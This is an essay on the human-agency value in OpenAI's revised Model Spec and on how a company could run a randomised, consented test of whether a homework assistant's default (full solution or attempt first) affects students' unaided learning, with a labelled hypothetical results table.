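OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, now also refers to users' abilities. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the update also adds principles on strengthening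 people's capacity to understand, choose and act.

A capacity to understand and act can include acting with AI's help, so it is broader than unaided performance. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a rental contract may understand it better and make their own decision without ever wanting to read contracts alone. The value therefore doesn't commit OpenAI to making users independent of the assistant, and it shouldn't for many tasks.

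It can also conflict with another of the five values, faithfulness to human intent. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict. Suppose a student who has said they want to learn French asks for a finished translation ten minutes before a deadline. Giving the translation would fulfil the request, but a hint would better serve the student's longer-term goal. The document doesn't treat intent as literal obedience, so a model could reasonably give the translation now and offer to practise the difficult phrases later.

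The Model Spec describes behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for, and OpenAI says its current models don't fully match it. Grading conversations could show whether the models follow the agency principles, but finding out whether people become more capable would require testing the people.

### A product test that includes unaided work

A company could run such a test with tools it already has. Suppose it makes a homework assistant and wants to know whether the default should be a full solution or a request for the student's own attempt. The test could work as follows:

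1. The company invites students to join a study that includes two short tests without AI, and gets consent before anyone is assigned to a version.
2. An outside research group randomly assigns each student to a default for two weeks. Students can still ask for a full solution under either one.
3. At the end, everyone solves some new problems with the assistant. A randomly chosen half of each group then solves comparable problems without it, in case taking this test affects the later one.
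4. Six weeks later, everyone takes a new unaided test, including those who have stopped using the product.
5. Schools that have agreed to take part provide scores from a supervised exam.

Getting consent first matters because students who dislike a version may be less willing to take a test for the company. If the company asked afterwards, refusals from frustrated students might be more common in the attempt-first group, which would make that group look better than it was.

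The test has to include people who stop using the assistant, as the Estonian experience suggests. Suppose 100 students are assigned to a demanding tutor. Forty keep using it and later average 75 points on a test without help, while 60 switch to an app that gives answers and average 55. The average for all 100 is 63. Another 100 students are assigned to a more relaxed tutor, all keep using it, and they average 68. If the company tested only active users, the demanding tutor would appear seven points better, even though the students assigned to it averaged five points lower overall.

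Recruitment would be much easier for a large company than for a university. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 students in each group to finish the later test. If one in ten invited students finished it, the company would need to invite 31,400, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Paying each finisher 20 dollars would cost about 63,000 dollars. But the people who respond may be unusually keen, so the result might not apply to everyone. School exams help with this problem because students take them anyway.

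Supervised exams also reduce the secret AI use that warnings failed to stop in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. For the other unaided tests, the company could pay for some randomly chosen students to take them in a supervised room and compare their scores with those of students tested at home. If the difference between the two versions appears only at home, secret AI use is a likely explanation.

Researchers can make the main comparison without reading students' conversations, because they need to know only which version each student was assigned and how the student scored. A school could send exam results to the outside group under a code, so that the company never receives a named student's marks and the school never sees the chats. For children, the British standards also call for a data protection assessment and privacy notices that children can understand. Teachers and employers should not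 see individual scores, or students may have good reason to refuse the test.

An outside group should also write the questions and keep them from the company until the test is over. Otherwise, the company could train the assistant to drill students on those exact problems. The company could also test 20 small changes and publish only the one that seems to help, which might be due to chance. This would be harder to hide if the company registered each study and its main outcome in advance and published all the results.

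The report could then put the results side by side, as in this made-up example:

| Outcome | Full solution by default | Attempt first by default | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the assistant | 88% | 81% | −7 (−9 to −5) |
| Unaided score on the same day | 58% | 63% | +5 (+2 to +8) |
| Unaided score six weeks later | 51% | 53% | +2 (0 to +4) |
| Supervised school exam | 61% | 62% | +1 (−1 to +3) |
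| Still using the product after six weeks | 70% | 55% | −15 (−18 to −12) |

If the company saw only the first and last rows, it would probably choose full solutions. The unaided scores are a reason to reconsider, although asking for an attempt has a small advantage after six weeks and an uncertain one in the exam. The company might try a version that asks for one quick attempt and then gives the solution. The report should also include the dates, the model version and the number of people in each group who took each test.

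A new model may come out before the six-week results are ready. The company could repeat the same-day test for each major update and run the longer follow-up less often, or whenever it finds in conversation logs that the assistant has begun to teach differently.

This design compares two versions of a product, so it can't show whether students would learn more without AI. A company can't make its users give up other chatbots, and turning off its own would send many of them to a rival. To find out, the company would have to fund a smaller trial like the one for study mode, with a control group that agrees to work without AI and an exam that clearly prohibits AI.
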